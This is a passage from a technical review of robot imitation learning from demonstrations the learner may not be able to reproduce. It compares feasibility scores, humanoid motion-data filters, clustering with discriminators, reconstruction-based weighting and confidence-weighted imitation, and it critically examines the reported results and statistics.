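| Walker | 261 ± 6 | 227 ± 24 | 3,144 ± 24 | 3,098 ± 118 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,444 ± 441 | 2,594 ± 509 | 2,831 ± 293 | 3,229 ± 170 |
| Hopper | 3,010 ± 362 | 1,916 ± 750 | 3,330 ± 115 | 3,460 ± 87 |

The trained-policy score gave the highest return on every body. On the walker, imitation failed almost completely without this score but matched the demonstrations' return with it. On the half-cheetah and the hopper, plain imitation already reached 76% and 87% of the demonstrations' return, even though the mixes were meant to defeat it, so there was less room for improvement. SAIL, which follows the demonstrated states closely without any score, did worse than plain adversarial imitation on all four bodies.

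For each setting, Cao and colleagues also report the highest p-value from comparing their method with each of the others, which corresponds to its strongest competitor. A p-value is the probability of seeing, by chance, a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Setting | Highest p-value | Competitor |
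|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 0.116 | Replay score |
| Walker, first setting | 2.55 × 10⁻¹⁴ | No weights |
| Walker, second setting | 0.297 | Replay score |
| Half-cheetah, first setting | 0.188 | Replay score |
| Half-cheetah, second setting | 0.0037 | Replay score |
| Hopper | 0.026 | No weights |

The improvement over the replay score was not significant in three of the six settings, but the two scores may still not be equally good. Five runs are too few to detect a moderate difference when the returns vary this much between runs. On the swimmer, for example, returns with the replay score had a standard deviation of 39 around a mean of 48. The hopper result may also be weaker than it looks. A one-sided t-test on the published means and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.12 for the swimmer, which agrees with the reported value, but about 0.05 for the hopper. A two-sided test would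 double both p-values.

The evidence that the trained-policy score beats no weighting is strong for the walker and reasonable for the swimmer. The evidence that it beats the replay score is strong only where replay failed badly, as it did on the walker and the hopper. Both of those bodies can fall over, and a trained policy learns to stay upright because falling would take it away from the demonstration.

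### Varying the amount of data

Cao and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations from the dissimilar demonstrators while keeping the useful ones fixed. Every method's return fell as they added more, but their method's stayed the highest throughout. The score therefore reduces the harm from these demonstrations but does not eliminate it.

Another experiment used a fifth of each demonstrator's data, which left only ten demonstrations from each of the two similar demonstrators. The walker's return was 3,138, almost the same as with all the data, and the swimmer's fell from 74 to 68. Plain imitation on the walker had a return of 277 with the same smaller set, so its failure came from the mix of demonstrations and not from a shortage of data.

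The score can also guide the collection of new data. On the swimmer, Cao and colleagues began with one demonstration from each demonstrator, then requested more from demonstrators chosen with probability proportional to the average score of their demonstrations. This did better than choosing demonstrators with equal probability, but the difference was not statistically significant. The method makes sense only if a demonstrator's first demonstrations are typical.

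In another test on the swimmer, Cao and colleagues compared their method with one that learns to translate the states and actions of one body into those of another. The translation method had a return of 5, compared with 31 for plain imitation. It normally learns from random movements of both bodies, but here it had only the demonstrations for one of them. They add that an exact translation between two such bodies may not exist. Translation is a poor substitute for scoring under these conditions, but the test does not show how well it would do with the data it was designed for.

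### The robot arm and the cost of training

For the bookshelf task, Cao and colleagues used the same mix of 48 demonstrations in simulation as on the real robot. They built the final policy by training a generative network to produce the next gripper position and then calculating the joint movements that would reach it, rather than by adversarial imitation. The reward was 5,000 for placing the book, with 10,000 subtracted for a collision and a further penalty for the number of steps.

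On the real arm, the policy had an average return of 2,746 ± 2,712, slightly above the demonstrations' 2,531 ± 362. In simulation, the policy averaged 2,127 ± 5,053 and the demonstrations 1,823 ± 110. The policy's large spreads suggest that some of its attempts still ended badly, since the penalty for a single collision exceeds the reward for several successes. In the comparison with the replay score, the p-values on the real arm were 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ for the return and 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ for the success rate over 100 trials. If all the trials used one trained policy, these p-values show that this policy was better than the one it was compared with, but not that another training run would give the same result.

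In simulation, training the feasibility policy took about 500,000 steps, or 0.7% of the roughly 70 million used for the final imitation learning. Even if each of the four demonstrators needed 500,000 steps, the total would be less than 3%. On the arm, the feasibility policy took about 5,100 steps and the final training about 25,600. Cao and colleagues call this negligible too, although a fifth more practice on a real robot takes noticeable time and causes wear. The added training stays small partly because they train one policy per demonstrator, which also causes the problem with demonstrations that diverge from the same state.

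### Tracking policies as filters for humanoid robots

Large collections of recorded human movement contain thousands of demonstrations, many of which a humanoid robot cannot perform. The usual procedure is to convert each recording to the robot's proportions and joints, which is called retargeting, and then train a tracking policy to reproduce the result in simulation. Training shows which motions the policy can follow, so it can also be used to filter the demonstrations.

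He, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human-to-Humanoid Real-Time Whole-Body Teleoperation*, used this idea for the Unitree H1, a full-sized humanoid. They started with AMASS, a collection of about 13,000 motion-capture sequences. They fitted a model of the human body to the robot's proportions, matched the positions of 12 joints, and removed sequences that looked unsafe, such as sitting on the ground, which left about 10,000.

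He and colleagues then trained a single tracking policy on all 10,000 sequences. The policy was privileged, meaning it received information in simulation that a real robot could not measure accurately, including the position and speed of every part of the body. It also received the next frame of the motion, so it could follow motions that diverge from the same state. They did not vary friction, weight or delays during this training, as they would for a policy meant for a real robot. They dropped every sequence the policy failed to track, which left about 8,500, or 85% of the converted sequences and about 65% of the original collection.

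A sequence counts as a failure if the average distance between the robot's body parts and their targets exceeds half a metre at any moment. Unlike a discounted sum, this rule weights every moment of a motion equally. However, it only gives a pass or fail, so a sequence that the robot tracks 40 cm off counts the same as a perfect one.

The privileged policy, which He and colleagues treat as an upper limit on what the robot can do, can overestimate or underestimate the robot's abilities. With perfect information in simulation, it may manage motions that the real robot could not, especially since its training left out the disturbances that a real robot meets. It may also fail on feasible motions, because one policy has to learn 10,000 sequences and may neglect rare or difficult ones. To reduce this risk, He and colleagues trained it more often on the sequences it was still failing. *PHUMA* also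 objects that filters of this kind may reject feasible motions simply because they are unlike the tracker's training data.

The training reward can also make a feasible motion look impossible. *KungfuBot* (Xie, Han and colleagues, 2025) studied the common reward exp(−x/σ), where x is the tracking error and σ sets how much error the reward tolerates. If the error falls from 1.5 to 1.4 with σ = 0.2, the reward rises only from 0.0006 to 0.0009, which gives the policy almost nothing to learn from. With σ = 1, it rises from 0.22 to 0.25. With a much larger σ, the reward stays near 1 and again hardly changes.

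Xie and colleagues show, in a simplified model, that the best tolerance σ equals the average error of the finished policy. Nobody knows this error in advance, so they start with a large σ and lower it as the measured error falls. Different fixed values of σ worked well on different motions, while the adaptive σ was close to the best on all of them. A filter whose tracker uses one fixed tolerance for every motion will therefore probably reject some motions that a better-tuned tracker could learn.

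This effect may be large. On motions that Xie and colleagues classed as easy, their tracker had an average global position error of 53 mm, against 234 mm for OmniH2O, a later system from the same line of work as He and colleagues'. A fixed error limit between these values would accept most of the easy motions with Xie and colleagues' tracker and reject most of them with OmniH2O.

*HuG* (2026), a system that teaches a humanoid to grasp objects, resolves this ambiguity by including the controller in the definition. It first removes trajectories that violate the robot's geometric limits, then replays the rest in simulation through the controller that runs on the real robot, at the same 50 commands per second. Among other conditions, the largest error in the hand's position must stay below a set limit. This standard is appropriate if the new policy will send its commands through that controller,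 because the policy can't use a motion that the controller cannot perform, even if the robot's body could. Anyone who changes the controller has to run the filter again, since the kneeling motion that the TWIST2 controller could not perform would fail this test with TWIST2 but might pass after an upgrade.

### Physics-based filters that need no tracker

Training a tracker on a whole collection takes a lot of computing time. Xie and colleagues criticise ExBody2, an earlier system, for this because it trains an initial policy on all motions and uses the policy's error to grade their difficulty. They filter the motions with a calculation instead.

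Their test measures the distance on the ground between the point directly below the body's centre of mass and the centre of pressure, the point where the ground's support acts on average. The two points coincide when a person stands still, and a large distance between them suggests that the body should be falling. A frame is stable if the distance is below a threshold. A motion passes if its first and last frames are stable and no run of unstable frames is longer than a set limit. Allowing short unstable runs presumably lets jump kicks pass, since a body in the air has no centre of pressure.

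Xie and colleagues calculate both points on a model of the human body reconstructed from video, before adapting the motion to the robot. The test therefore mainly detects reconstruction errors and movements in which no person could stay balanced. It does not detect a kick that is too fast for the robot's motors.

The filter accepted six of ten motions and rejected four, and a separate policy was then trained on each one. On the accepted motions, the policies consistently got through most of the sequence before failing. On the rejected ones, the best policy got through 54% on average. Because each motion had its own policy, competition between motions could not explain the failures. This is a good check on whether the filter agrees with the more compute-intensive test of training a policy, but ten motions are too few to estimate how often the filter rejects a feasible motion.

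*PHUMA* also filters the motion directly, starting from Humanoid-X, a collection of 231 hours of movement taken largely from internet videos. Motions reconstructed from video often have no reliable floor, so the filter first estimates the ground level from the heights of the feet across all frames. It then cuts each recording into four-second clips and drops those with excessive jerk, poor foot contact or poor balance. Cutting first preserves the good parts of a flawed recording. The filtering kept 62 hours, or 27% of the collection.

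*LIMMT* scores each motion in a physics simulator. It starts from 100, subtracts penalties for six faults, including floating, sinking into the floor, sliding feet and exceeding the joints' speed limits, and keeps motions that score at least 90. Each penalty is weighted by how much that fault harmed training in experiments. The penalties show why a motion scored low, whereas a tracker's failure doesn't show whether the recording is faulty or the motion is just hard to learn.

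### How much filtering improved humanoid tracking

The table compares policies trained on the same collection with and without a filter. Each figure is the percentage of test motions the robot followed to the end in simulation. The tests differ between rows.

| Source | Filter | Share kept | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Privileged tracker | 85% | 67.9% | 72.5% |
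| *PHUMA*, own test set | Calculated from the motion | 27% | 50.6% | 87.0% |
| *PHUMA*, new videos | Calculated from the motion | 27% | 39.1% | 79.6% |
| *LIMMT*, Any2Track policy | Simulator score | Not given | 94.2% | 95.4% |
| *LIMMT*, TWIST2 policy | Simulator score | Not given | 82.5% | 84.3% |

Filtering helped in every case, but the gains varied widely. They were large for Humanoid-X, where many motions are faulty reconstructions from video, and small for AMASS, which consists of motion capture and contains fewer errors. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from removing corrupted recordings, and less from removing sound motions that are too demanding for the robot.

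He and colleagues ran the most direct test of a tracker as a filter. They tested both policies on all 10,000 converted sequences, including those the privileged policy had failed, so the comparison did not favour the filtered policy. The privileged policy succeeded on 85.5%, so a deployable policy was unlikely to do much better. However, they report one figure per policy with no spread between runs, so the 4.6-point difference could partly reflect chance.

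In a separate experiment, they trained on random subsets of the filtered collection. Success fell from 72.5% with the full collection to 61.3% with a tenth of it. Since discarding good data lowers success, a filter has to remove enough harmful motions to make up for any good ones it discards.

The gain on *PHUMA*'s own test set exaggerates the benefit, because the test motions had passed the same filter as the training motions. The gain was just as large on the 504 newly recorded videos, which are a better test. Each of the four filters alone raised success on those videos to between 74% and 78%, so they mostly remove the same bad clips. On vertical movements in the new videos, however, success was 62.8% with the jerk filter alone and 59.6% with all four, a small difference that is relevant to how strict such a filter should be.

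*LIMMT* averages its results over ten training runs, which makes its small gains more credible. Its test set has 140 motions, so an improvement of 1.2 points with the Any2Track policy means fewer than two extra motions per run. It also compares its filter with the one from PHC, an earlier physics-based controller. PHC's filter gave 94.8% with Any2Track and 84.5% with TWIST2, so the two are about equally good on this measure, although *LIMMT*'s filter gave slightly lower position errors.

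Filtering mattered more when *LIMMT* selected a small training set for variety. With 3% of the collection, success was 95.6% when the physics filter came first and 91.1% without it. A method that searches for unusual motions tends to pick broken ones, such as a figure hovering above the floor, because they differ from the rest of the data. It is therefore better to check feasibility before selecting demonstrations for diversity.

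An infeasible motion can also be repaired instead of discarded. *Make Tracking Easy* (2026) applies the filter from *PHUMA*, checks the motions against the robot's joints, and then uses a physics engine to correct the remaining inconsistencies. It trains a network on the corrected motions to convert human movement to robot movement. Repair keeps more of the data, but the corrected motions no longer match what the person did. A small change in the timing of a step is harmless in a walk, but in a task with objects the correction may put the hand in the wrong place.

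## Scoring by comparison with the learner's own experience

A learner collects feasible transitions as it trains by trial and error, and a demonstrated transition that closely resembles one of these is probably feasible too. Scores based on this resemblance need no inverse dynamics model and no step-by-step attempt to follow each demonstration. However, they depend on what the learner has already done, which may be much less than what it can do.

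### Demonstrations of several kinds

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Dynamics Imitation Learning from Multimodal Demonstrations*, start from the main weakness of the feasibility MDP, which is that one policy cannot follow demonstrations that leave the same state in different directions. Such conflicts are common when demonstrators have different bodies, because each adopts behaviour that suits its own dynamics. Qiu and colleagues also argue that the feasibility MDP is slow to train, since a policy can learn to match a state only after it matches all the earlier ones.

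Their solution is to sort the demonstrations into groups and score each group separately. They cannot sort by comparing demonstrations step by step, because the recordings differ in length. Instead, they take two short pieces from each demonstration, 15 or 20 states long, and train a recurrent neural network F to turn each piece into a list of 128 numbers. The training is contrastive, meaning that it makes the lists similar for pieces of the same demonstration and dissimilar for pieces of different ones. At the same time, the method keeps K cluster centres, assigns each piece to the nearest centre, and pulls the piece's list towards it:

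L = L_contrast + (λ/2) ‖F(piece) − centre‖²

After training, each demonstration goes into the group whose centre is nearest to one piece sampled from it. The contrastive part of the loss pushes apart any two demonstrations, including two that do the task in the same way, so the second part has to keep such pairs together. Values of λ from 0.003 to 0.1 worked well, while values above 1 put nearly all demonstrations into one or two groups.

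With too few clusters, different behaviours stay mixed, and the final policy had a lower and more variable return. Extra clusters only add computing time, so it is safer to choose too many than too few. Qiu and colleagues used five clusters for the simulated bodies and ten for the other tasks. They note that the number of behaviours need not match the number of sources, since data collected on different days may contain the same few behaviours.

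### Transferability within a cluster

For each cluster, Qiu and colleagues train a policy and a discriminator by adversarial imitation. After training, they score each demonstrated transition by the discriminator's estimated probability that it came from the learner, and they call this score transferability. They then train the final policy on all the clusters together, sampling each transition in proportion to its score.

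A score close to 1 suggests that the learner can achieve the transition, but feasible transitions usually score lower. A perfect discriminator gives

score = p_learner / (p_learner + p_demonstrator)

where each p is how often that agent produces the transition. If every demonstration in a cluster is feasible and the policy copies them perfectly, the two frequencies are equal and every transition scores 0.5. If a share φ of the cluster is feasible and the policy reproduces only that share, it visits those transitions 1/φ times as often as the demonstrator does, so they score 1/(1 + φ). That is 0.67 when half the cluster is feasible and 0.91 when a tenth is. Infeasible transitions score 0. This unevenness does little harm, because the sampling depends on relative scores and no feasible transition gets more than twice the weight of another.

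A perfect discriminator also brings back the yes-or-no test, since transitions slightly beyond the learner's reach score 0, as do those far beyond it. In practice, the network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, which makes the boundary less sharp. The discriminator can use any consistent difference between the two sets of data, even one unrelated to feasibility. Recordings of people contain tracking noise that a robot's own motion lacks, so a strong discriminator could give feasible human demonstrations very low scores. The experiments did not test this because every demonstration came from a simulator.

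### Returns against the feasibility MDP

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on three simulated bodies, a driving task and a simulated Franka arm that pushes a box across a desk. In the driving task, obstacle widths differed between demonstrators, and one demonstrator's car was five times as fast as the learner's. On the arm, each of three demonstrators had one disabled joint and the learner had two. The method achieved the highest return in all five environments.

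Qiu and colleagues also varied the mix of demonstrations. For each mix, the table lists the proportion of demonstrations from each of four demonstrators. The hopper demonstrators had gravity of 15, 9.8, 2 and 1, and the learner had 12. The walker demonstrators had foot friction of 24.8, 9.9, 3.9 and 1.1, and the learner had 19.9. The demonstrators at the end of each list differ most from the learner.

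| Body and mix | No weights | Replay score | Feasibility MDP | Clusters and discriminators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 1:1:1:1 | 2,926 ± 468 | 1,547 ± 362 | 2,947 ± 412 | 3,259 ± 198 |
| Hopper, 1:1:10:10 | 2,137 ± 685 | 836 ± 218 | 2,791 ± 468 | 3,049 ± 331 |
| Hopper, 1:1:50:50 | 739 ± 184 | 764 ± 260 | 1,276 ± 458 | 2,890 ± 556 |
| Walker, 1:2:2:2 | 318 ± 290 | 1,688 ± 218 | 283 ± 190 | 2,077 ± 216 |
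| Walker, 1:2:5:5 | 288 ± 72 | 345 ± 92 | 249 ± 37 | 1,731 ± 73 |
| Walker, 1:2:20:20 | 287 ± 74 | 345 ± 73 | 339 ± 131 | 1,629 ± 87 |

On the hopper, the return fell by only 11% between the easiest mix and the hardest, while the feasibility MDP's return fell by 57%. On the walker, the feasibility MDP had a lower average return than plain imitation in three of four mixes, and its small lead in the 1:2:20:20 mix was well within the spread. This contradicts Cao and colleagues' own tests, where it brought the walker up to the level of the demonstrations. The settings differed, but how the two groups used the feasibility MDP may matter more. Cao and colleagues trained one feasibility policy per demonstrator, while Qiu and colleagues treat the demonstrations as an unlabelled mixture and describe the feasibility MDP as fitting a single policy to it. If their baseline used one policy for all four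 demonstrators, it faced a harder problem than its designers intended, and much of the gap shows the value of separating the demonstrations, which requires no clustering if the demonstrators are labelled.

Other evidence suggests that the discriminators also help. In the driving task, Qiu and colleagues removed the clustering and scored all the demonstrations with one discriminator. This version did worse than the full method but better than plain imitation.

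They also tested a remedy Cao and Sadigh had suggested for the replay score, training the inverse model on data from a rough imitation policy instead of random movement. On the hopper, this raised the return in three of six mixes and lowered it in the other three, and the return was always below that of plain imitation. Better training data alone was therefore not enough to make the replay score work on a body that can fall over.

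The main drawback is the number of policies that must be trained. Ten clusters require ten rounds of adversarial imitation before the final one, whereas the feasibility MDP added less than 3% to the practice in simulation. The clusters can train in parallel, but Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that training hundreds or thousands of them may be impractical. They also warn that this much practice may be unsafe on a real robot. Finally, they note that they assume the demonstrations are optimal for the learner's task, so a poor but feasible demonstration would receive a good score.

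### Reconstructing the learner's transitions

Qiu and colleagues set the scores once, after the cluster policies have finished training. Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, update them throughout the training of a single policy. Two of these researchers also developed FABCO, the one-step check with learned models. They argue that accurate models are hard to build for a walking robot, whose motion depends on contact and balance.

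Their method, EF-GAIfO, adds a reconstruction model to adversarial imitation from state-only demonstrations. The model is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. It trains only on transitions the learner has made, so it should rebuild familiar transitions well and unfamiliar ones badly. One training iteration runs as follows:

1. The current policy controls the learner for a short time (30 steps in each copy of the environment in the simplest experiment), and the learner stores its transitions.
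2. The discriminator gives each transition a reward of −log(1 − D), where D is its estimate that the transition came from the demonstrations.
3. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, updates the policy with these rewards.
4. The reconstruction model trains on a batch of the learner's transitions.
5. The reconstruction model then rebuilds a batch of demonstrated transitions, and the size of its errors sets their weights.
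6. The discriminator trains on both batches, with each demonstrated transition counting in proportion to its weight.

To compute the error e, the method takes the larger of the squared errors in the two consecutive states for each coordinate, then averages over the coordinates. The weight is (τ_high − e)/(τ_high − τ_low), limited to the range from 0 to 1. The thresholds τ_low and τ_high depend on the demonstrations' errors and become more lenient during training.

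Suppose a learner can move at most 25 mm per step along a line, and a demonstration moves 40 mm in one step. If the model rebuilds the starting point exactly but places the endpoint at 25 mm, the squared error is 15² = 225 mm². With thresholds of 100 and 400 mm², the weight is (400 − 225)/300, or about 0.58.

The weight w enters the policy's reward, which is log(1 + w·p_demonstrator/p_learner) with a perfect discriminator. For a transition that the demonstrator and learner produce equally often, the reward is 0.69 when w = 1 and 0.13 when w = 0.14. A low weight therefore reduces the reward for approaching an infeasible demonstration but does not remove it.

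### Point-mass results

Takebayashi and colleagues first tested the method on a point that moves across a plane from (0, 0) to (8, 0) under a speed limit. In the multi-speed setting, ten demonstrations respected the limit and ten followed nearly the same path but exceeded it. The multi-path setting had ten demonstrations of each of five paths, only two of which were feasible. The comparison methods were GAIfO, which gives every demonstration the same weight, and WGAIfO, a state-only version of a method that learns weights for imperfect demonstrations. Each policy made ten attempts, and the paper reports 20 training runs per method.

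| Setting | EF-GAIfO | WGAIfO | GAIfO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-speed, success | 90.0 ± 30.0% | 20.0 ± 44.7% | 15.0 ± 35.7% |
| Multi-path, success | 100.0 ± 0.0% | 20.0 ± 41.0% | 50.0 ± 50.0% |

The spreads show that each trained policy either succeeded in all ten attempts or failed in all ten. For example, 18 policies that always succeeded and two that always failed give exactly 90 ± 30%. The 200 attempts per setting therefore amount to 20 independent results, which is still enough to establish the advantage over GAIfO.

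The table gives WGAIfO's standard deviation in the multi-speed setting as 44.7 points, which is inconsistent with the description because a mean of 20% over 20 runs cannot have a standard deviation above 41 points. The reported value fits five runs with one success. Even with five runs, the gap between 18 successes in 20 and one in five would be unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.005 in Fisher's exact test).

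The next table shows the average weight that EF-GAIfO gave to each kind of demonstration early and late in training.

| Setting | Demonstrations | Iteration 100 | Iteration 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-speed | Feasible | 0.142 | 0.924 |
| Multi-speed | Infeasible | 0.016 | 0.141 |
| Multi-path | Feasible | 0.152 | 0.721 |
| Multi-path | Infeasible | 0.0035 | 0.0707 |

Takebayashi and colleagues conclude that the estimates separate feasible from infeasible demonstrations better as experience accumulates. The difference between the weights grew, but the ratio shrank. In the multi-speed setting, feasible demonstrations had about nine times the weight of infeasible ones at iteration 100 and less than seven times at iteration 3,000. In the multi-path setting, the ratio fell from 43 to 10. The loosening thresholds raise all the weights regardless of what the learner has experienced, so a run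 with fixed thresholds would be needed to separate their effect from that of experience.

A high ratio is also not enough on its own. WGAIfO gave infeasible demonstrations almost no weight by the end, but its weights for feasible ones in the multi-speed setting varied from run to run (0.402 ± 0.473). In some runs, it must have given feasible demonstrations almost no weight either, leaving the policy little to imitate.

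### A four-legged robot with a gripper

In the second test, a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot had to walk about two metres to an object and pick it up. People recorded 30 demonstrations with a handheld device, ten for each of three object positions, and deliberately included fast reaches and steep forward tilts that the robot might not manage. The policy sent commands for speed, turning, tilt and the gripper to a separate walking controller that Takebayashi and colleagues had trained beforehand.

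| Test | EF-GAIfO | WGAIfO | GAIfO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, three fixed positions | 84–88% | 35–39% | 37–42% |
| Simulation, random positions | 85.8 ± 7.4% | 26.4 ± 44.1% | 35.4 ± 18.1% |
| Real robot, all positions | 30 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

The simulation figures are averages over five training runs with 100 attempts each. WGAIfO's spread is large because some of its runs learned the task and others almost entirely failed. WGAIfO's policies often tilted the robot so far that the gripper hit the ground and could not close, as one would expect from imitating infeasible tilts. GAIfO's policies more often missed the object.

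The hardware results, from ten attempts per position, are strong evidence that the policy trained with EF-GAIfO transfers better than the others, but they can't show how much the outcome would vary between training runs. Nobody measured which human demonstrations the robot could perform, so the test supports the method as a whole more than it supports the accuracy of the weights.

### Unvisited transitions and impossible ones

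At iteration 100, when the learner had little experience, the slow demonstrations in the multi-speed setting had an average weight of 0.142. All of them were feasible, but their weights were low because the learner had not yet moved in that way. A filter applied at that stage would have discarded nearly all the useful data. EF-GAIfO avoids this by continuing to update the weights, but that helps only if the learner eventually visits the relevant transitions.

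The weights partly determine what experience the learner gains, because they shape the discriminator, which sets the reward that guides the learner. If a robot can go round an obstacle on either side and its early attempts happen to go left, demonstrations on the left become familiar, gain weight and attract the policy, while those on the right stay unfamiliar. The robot will still do the task, but the final weights will make a feasible route look infeasible. This may be why the final weights of feasible demonstrations in the multi-path setting averaged only 0.721, although the published averages do not show whether the two feasible paths received different weights.

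The loop can also raise the weight of infeasible demonstrations. A policy that earns some reward near an infeasible motion will practise as close to it as it can, and the reconstruction model will get better at reconstructing similar motions. In the point-mass task, an episode ends when the policy exceeds the speed limit. If that last step is stored with the learner's transitions, the model also trains on a few infeasible steps.

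A low weight is hardest to interpret for difficult motions. Steep tilts lost weight as the Go2's training progressed, and Takebayashi and colleagues describe these as motions that are difficult for the robot to reproduce. But steep tilts would also lose weight if the robot could learn them with more practice but fell over and stopped trying. Another limit is that the robot never experiences motions its walking controller cannot produce. Training a separate policy to follow a low-weight demonstration, as in the feasibility MDP, would be a sensible check before deleting it.

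Reconstruction can also succeed on transitions that the learner has never made. An autoencoder with a large enough middle layer can learn to copy its input, and would then rebuild a 40 mm step as accurately as a 25 mm one. A small middle layer is meant to prevent this by compressing the input. In the point-mass task, the model compresses the four coordinates of a transition into two numbers, which is enough to encode a position along a path and a speed but not every possible movement. For the Go2, the model uses eight numbers. The right size depends on the robot and the task. If the layer is too small, the model reconstructs even feasible transitions poorly, and if it is too large, the model reconstructs infeasible ones well. Takebayashi and colleagues do not report results for other sizes.

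Even a well-chosen size allows false combinations. If a learner has moved slowly near a wall and fast in open space, its model may accurately rebuild a fast step near the wall. Takebayashi and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. Their estimate mainly captures what the robot's body can do, but feasibility also depends on terrain, obstacles, object positions and contact. A step that is easy on a flat floor may be impossible on loose gravel, yet the two look identical if the state records only the robot's own motion. They propose adding camera and depth information to the model.

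Comparison with the learner's experience has one clear advantage over the one-step check, because that experience contains only states the learner has reached from its starting position. The late steps of the bookshelf's sideways route would therefore be missing from the three-joint arm's experience.

### Classifiers that select human data

Methods that learn from human video compare demonstrations with the robot's recorded behaviour in a similar way, but usually without letting the robot practise. *X-Diffusion* (Pace, Dan and colleagues, 2025) trains a classifier to distinguish human actions from robot actions, which come from ordinary demonstrations recorded on the robot. It uses the classifier's errors to decide how much the robot should learn from each human action.

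The method is designed for Diffusion Policy, a form of behaviour cloning that generates a short sequence of actions by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Training adds varying amounts of noise to recorded actions and teaches a network to recover the originals. At high noise, only the rough shape of a movement survives, so the network learns the general plan, while at low noise it learns details such as the angle of a grasp.

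Pace and colleagues convert hand movements in video into gripper positions, add noise to human and robot actions, and train a classifier to tell them apart. For each human action, they find the lowest noise level at which the classifier gives at least a 50% probability that the action came from a robot. They use the action to train the robot's policy only at that level and above. A person who lifts a pan from above moves much as the robot would, so that action is used at almost all noise levels. A grasp from the side, which the robot arm cannot perform, is used only at high noise levels, where it still shows which object to move and roughly where to put it.

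*Ambient Diffusion Policy*, by Wei, Pfaff and colleagues (2026), includes a bound that explains why noise has this effect. If all the actions lie within a region of diameter D, adding random noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the total variation distance between two sets of actions by at most D/(2σ). This distance is the largest difference between the two sets in the probability of any event, and it limits how well a classifier can tell them apart. When σ is 2D, the distance is at most 0.25, so even the best classifier would be right no more than 62.5% of the time on an equal mix.

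Pace and colleagues tested X-Diffusion on a Franka arm with five tasks, such as hanging a mug on a rack, using five robot demonstrations and 100 human ones per task. They also built a manually filtered set by replaying every human demonstration on the robot and removing the roughly half that failed. Policies trained on the filtered set did better than policies trained on everything, and X-Diffusion did better than both on all five tasks. They report that its average advantage over simple mixing and manual filtering was 16%. Each method had only ten attempts per task, so the ranking on any single task is uncertain, but the consistent order across tasks is better evidence.

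This result is relevant to whether to filter at all, because the half of the demonstrations that failed on the robot still contained something useful. It is weaker evidence on whether the classifier measures feasibility. Five robot demonstrations cover very few ways to do a task, and the classifier will tend to mark any other way as human, even if the robot could do it easily. It can also pick up errors in the hand tracking. However, Pace and colleagues found that human actions feasible for the robot became indistinguishable from robot actions at lower noise levels than infeasible ones. A wrong classification also does less harm than it would in a filter, because the action keeps its influence at high noise levels.

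Wei and colleagues apply the idea to poor or mismatched robot data more generally, including simulated demonstrations of a real task. A robot pushing a T-shaped block succeeded in 93.5% of 200 attempts when a classifier set the noise level for each sample, compared with 87.0% when one level per dataset was chosen by trial and error. The margins of error overlap, and Wei and colleagues report that the classifier does not always beat a search over noise levels, although the search takes substantial resources.

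A method can also select human data by its similarity to robot data, without testing feasibility. *SiMDex* (Lin, Ohkawa et al., 2026) searches about 32 million samples of human hand video for those most similar to each robot demonstration. It shortlists candidates by hand pose and the wording of the task instruction, then ranks them by wrist path and speed and by fingertip paths. Training on the 1.49 million most similar samples gave 61.7% success over three tasks with a two-handed robot, compared with 47.7% for an equal number of random samples.

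Lin and colleagues search for relevant data, and their random samples include many unrelated activities, so the gain over random sampling does not show that infeasible motions were the problem. The search may still remove some infeasible motions, since a human movement that matches a robot's wrist path and speed is probably within the robot's limits. But it would also miss any feasible technique that appears in none of the robot's own demonstrations.

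## Telling infeasible demonstrations from poor ones

The scores described so far estimate whether the learner can reproduce a demonstration, so a clumsy demonstration that the learner can copy exactly gets the highest score. Other methods estimate quality instead. Nearly all of them assume that the demonstrator and the learner have the same body, and they make predictable errors when the bodies differ.

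### Weighting by confidence

Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, treat the recorded data as a mixture. A share α of the steps comes from an expert and the rest from worse policies. If x is a step, meaning a state and the action taken in it, and p(x) is how often it appears, then

p(x) = α p_expert(x) + (1 − α) p_other(x)

Someone labels a few of the steps with a confidence r(x), the probability that the step came from the expert. Wu and colleagues argue that labels are cheaper than good demonstrations because a basketball fan can recognise a good play without being able to make it. By Bayes' rule, r(x) = α p_expert(x)/p(x), which rearranges to

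p_expert(x) = (r(x)/α) p(x)

Weighting each recorded step by its confidence divided by α, the share of the data that comes from the expert, makes the mixture match the expert's own behaviour. The mean of the confidence labels estimates α. Suppose 100 of 300 recorded steps come from the expert, and one kind of step accounts for 60 of the expert's steps and 30 of the others. Its confidence is 60/90, or 0.67, and its weight is 0.67/0.33 = 2. Weighting raises its share of the data from 30% to 60%, which matches its share of the expert's steps.

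Two-step importance weighting imitation learning (2IWIL) uses these weights in adversarial imitation. Few steps have confidence labels, so it first trains a classifier to predict the confidence of the rest. Let g be the classifier's output for a step with confidence r, ℓ(g) the penalty if the step came from the expert, and ℓ(−g) the penalty if it did not. The expected penalty is rℓ(g) + (1 − r)ℓ(−g), which equals r[ℓ(g) − ℓ(−g)] + ℓ(−g). The last term does not contain r, so 2IWIL can average it over all steps, labelled or not, which makes the estimate less noisy than one from the labelled steps alone.

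Any error in the classifier carries over into the imitation. Wu and colleagues' alternative, IC-GAIL, avoids the classifier by matching mixtures. It blends the learner's behaviour with the non-expert behaviour in the proportions of the dataset and trains the policy until a discriminator cannot tell the blend from the full dataset:

α p_learner + (1 − α) p_other = p

The non-expert part is the same in both mixtures, so they can match only if the learner behaves like the expert. Nobody can sample the non-expert part directly, but (1 − α) p_other(x) equals (1 − r(x)) p(x), so labelled steps weighted by 1 − r can replace those samples.

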